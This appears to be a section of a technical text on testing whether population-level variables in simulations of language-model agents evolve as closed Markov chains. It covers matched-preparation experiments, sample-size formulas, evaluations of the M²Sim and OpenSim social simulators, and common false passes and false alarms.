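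Software agents allow an experiment that is rarely possible with people. The experimenter prepares two populations with the same macro-value but different micro-states, runs each forward many times, and compares the results. If the macro-variable is closed, both populations have the same probabilities for every later macro-value.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a macro-value that matters for the forecast, such as 30 users among 100.
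2. Prepare micro-states that differ in something likely to matter. The 30 users could be the agents with the most contacts or the fewest, or they could have adopted A recently or long ago.
3. Restore each micro-state in full for every run, including the agents' memories, prompts and shared files. Run the preparations in random order, so that server load or an unannounced update affects them equally.
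4. Record the macro-variable after one step and at the forecast horizon, and compare the frequencies.

The number of runs depends on the difference that the experimenter wants to detect. To tell probabilities p₁ and p₂ apart with 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent level, each preparation needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

runs. Power is the chance of detecting a difference that exists. For 0.30 and 0.35, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4375/0.0025, or about 1,400 runs per preparation. For 0.30 and 0.31 it gives about 33,000. The contrarian voters with 0.255 and 0.010 need only a few dozen.

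Finding no significant difference does not establish closure. If each preparation rises in 30 per cent of its 1,400 runs, the true difference could be as large as 3.4 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. The experimenter should report that limit and check whether the forecast would be accurate enough with an error of that size at every step.

The one-step comparison needs no repeated runs if one randomly chosen agent updates at a time and the model's answer probabilities are available. The probability that the number of A users rises is then the sum of the B users' probabilities of answering A, divided by the number of agents. For 100 agents, computing this takes at most 100 queries per micro-state.

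Running the system for one step may not be enough when the experimenter can test only a few preparations. Longer runs can reveal the effects of differences that the macro-variable does not record. In the earlier example of an agent that may receive complaints about option B, neither a new user of B nor a settled one can return to A in one step, but after two steps the new user is back on A with probability 0.25 and the settled user with probability 0.125.

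The choice of preparations also determines what a failure means. If the test starts from states saved at two moments in a real log, with the same total but different histories, a failure involves states that the deployment does reach. Artificial preparations can also expose problems that appear in no log, such as the planning agent's hidden plan, and are especially relevant if an operator might intervene.

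### Simulators that learn a macro-signal

Some recent simulators learn a summary of a population from data and use it to guide language-model agents. *Coupling Macro Dynamics and Micro States for Long-Horizon Social Simulation* (Zhang, Ai and colleagues, 2026) describes one called M²Sim, which reproduces discussions on Chinese social media. At each step, a trained model predicts the share of users in each opinion state. A language model then writes the users' posts, given those shares and a written summary of the discussion so far.

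The researchers compared the simulated mix of actions with the real one using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. Over long discussions, M²Sim scored 0.31, while MF-LLM, an earlier simulator that keeps only the written summary, scored 1.25. Over short periods the two were nearly equal, at 0.045 and 0.049. The researchers also trained M²Sim without rewarding the shares model for accuracy over several steps. The short-period score hardly changed, but the long-discussion score rose from 0.31 to 0.88. A model that is accurate over short periods can therefore still be inaccurate over the period a deployer cares about.

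These results show that an explicit record of shares can improve forecasts of a discussion, but they do not test whether the shares are closed. The model that predicts the shares also receives their history, a description of each participant, and outside announcements. If the forecasts are accurate because of the descriptions, the shares alone are not enough. The scores measure agreement with posts by real people, not whether the simulated population has closed dynamics.

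*Rethinking Social Simulation in Open-Population Systems* (Zhang, Ai and colleagues, 2026) points out that M²Sim and MF-LLM are given the users who will take part at each step, information that a forecaster would not have. The paper's newer simulator, OpenSim, also predicts how many users will post and selects them from a pool. With a small language model, Qwen2-1.5B, OpenSim scored 1.14 when the pool was specific to the event and 2.08 when the pool was external, worse than the 1.25 of an MF-LLM that was given the real participants. Predicting participation is therefore much of the difficulty, and a good score from a simulator that receives this information in advance is weak evidence that it can make a real forecast.

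To test closure in such a system, an experimenter could run the simulated population many times and train three models to forecast its shares. The first would receive only the present shares and any outside announcements, the second would also receive past shares, and the third would also receive descriptions of the participants. Finding that neither addition improved forecasts on new runs would be evidence for closure. Starting the simulator from matched preparations would be a stronger test.

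### False passes and false alarms

A macro-variable can pass these tests without being closed, or fail them for reasons unrelated to the agents.

| Situation | Result | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The log covers only the steady state | False pass, because the micro-states that behave differently may not occur | Start runs from other micro-states |
| Runs rarely visit some states | False pass, because the data cannot reveal a difference there | Start extra runs in those states and report the largest difference still possible |
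| The lag is very long | False pass, because each observation is almost independent of the last | Check that the chain forecasts better than the long-run average |
| The bins are too coarse | False alarm, because grouping the values of a closed count can create memory | Repeat the test with finer bins |
| The provider updates the model in mid-run | False alarm, because past values help to identify the version | Test each version separately |
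| The experimenter prepares a state that the deployment never reaches | False alarm, unless someone might intervene | Repeat the test with saved states from real runs |

Coarse bins can introduce memory. In the currency game, the exact number of silver users is closed, and the majority has memory only because the forecaster discarded that number. Finer bins fix this, but each holds fewer observations, so the forecaster may need more runs before the test is informative.

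A model update can create apparent memory even if each version has none. Suppose the majority changes with probability 0.1 per step under the old version and 0.3 under the new one, and the log contains equally many steps from each. The chance of a change is then 0.25 if the majority also changed at the previous step and 0.19 if it did not. The previous step does not influence the agents, but it is evidence of which version is running. Pooling runs with different prompts or tools has the same effect.

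Fitting a chain to a log makes its long-run shares match the log's whether or not the macro-variable is closed, so that match does not count as a pass. Short runs from prepared states can also mislead. In the *Roundtable*, Giangreco and Caflisch warn that when runs are too short to settle, the fitted chain's stationary distribution usually resembles the distribution of the samples. A forecaster who started half the runs with an A majority could then mistake the effect of that choice for a finding about the population.

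### What to add after a failure

The second test can guide the repair. The forecaster can add candidate features one at a time and keep the one that most improves forecasts on new runs, which is usually an agent's type, position or memory. A feature that explains why two matched preparations diverged is an especially good candidate, because the experimenter can make it equal in both and check whether the difference disappears.

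A deployer who cannot see inside the agents can use the macro-variable's past values instead. *Lumpings of Markov chains, entropy rate preservation, and higher-order lumpability* (2012) considers macro-variables that become Markov when the last k values together are treated as the present state. The number of possible states grows quickly with k, but a short summary of the past is often enough. For example, the traveller in Oz could record whether it last snowed today, one day ago, two days ago or longer ago. The chance of snow tomorrow would then be 0.50, 0.375, 0.30 or about 0.32, respectively, with an error of at most half a percentage point.

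Where memory lasts longer, O'Connor and Huang recommend in the *Roundtable* that modellers include it explicitly, using an equation that gives each past moment its own influence on the next change. They do not expect better-chosen states to remove memory completely. The model may still forecast well, but the deployer has to give it a record of the past as well as today's total.

After adding any feature, the forecaster should repeat the tests on runs that were not used to choose it. Among twenty useless features tested at the 5 per cent significance level, one on average will seem to help.

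The deployer also has to repeat the tests when the population changes. A new model version, prompt, tool or pattern of contacts can alter the response functions or make a previously irrelevant difference between agents matter. A change in the number of agents can do the same if they read lists of one another's choices. Between such changes, the deployer can keep scoring one-step forecasts against what happens. If the scores worsen, or the population moves to totals that were rare in the test data, the deployer needs to prepare new runs.
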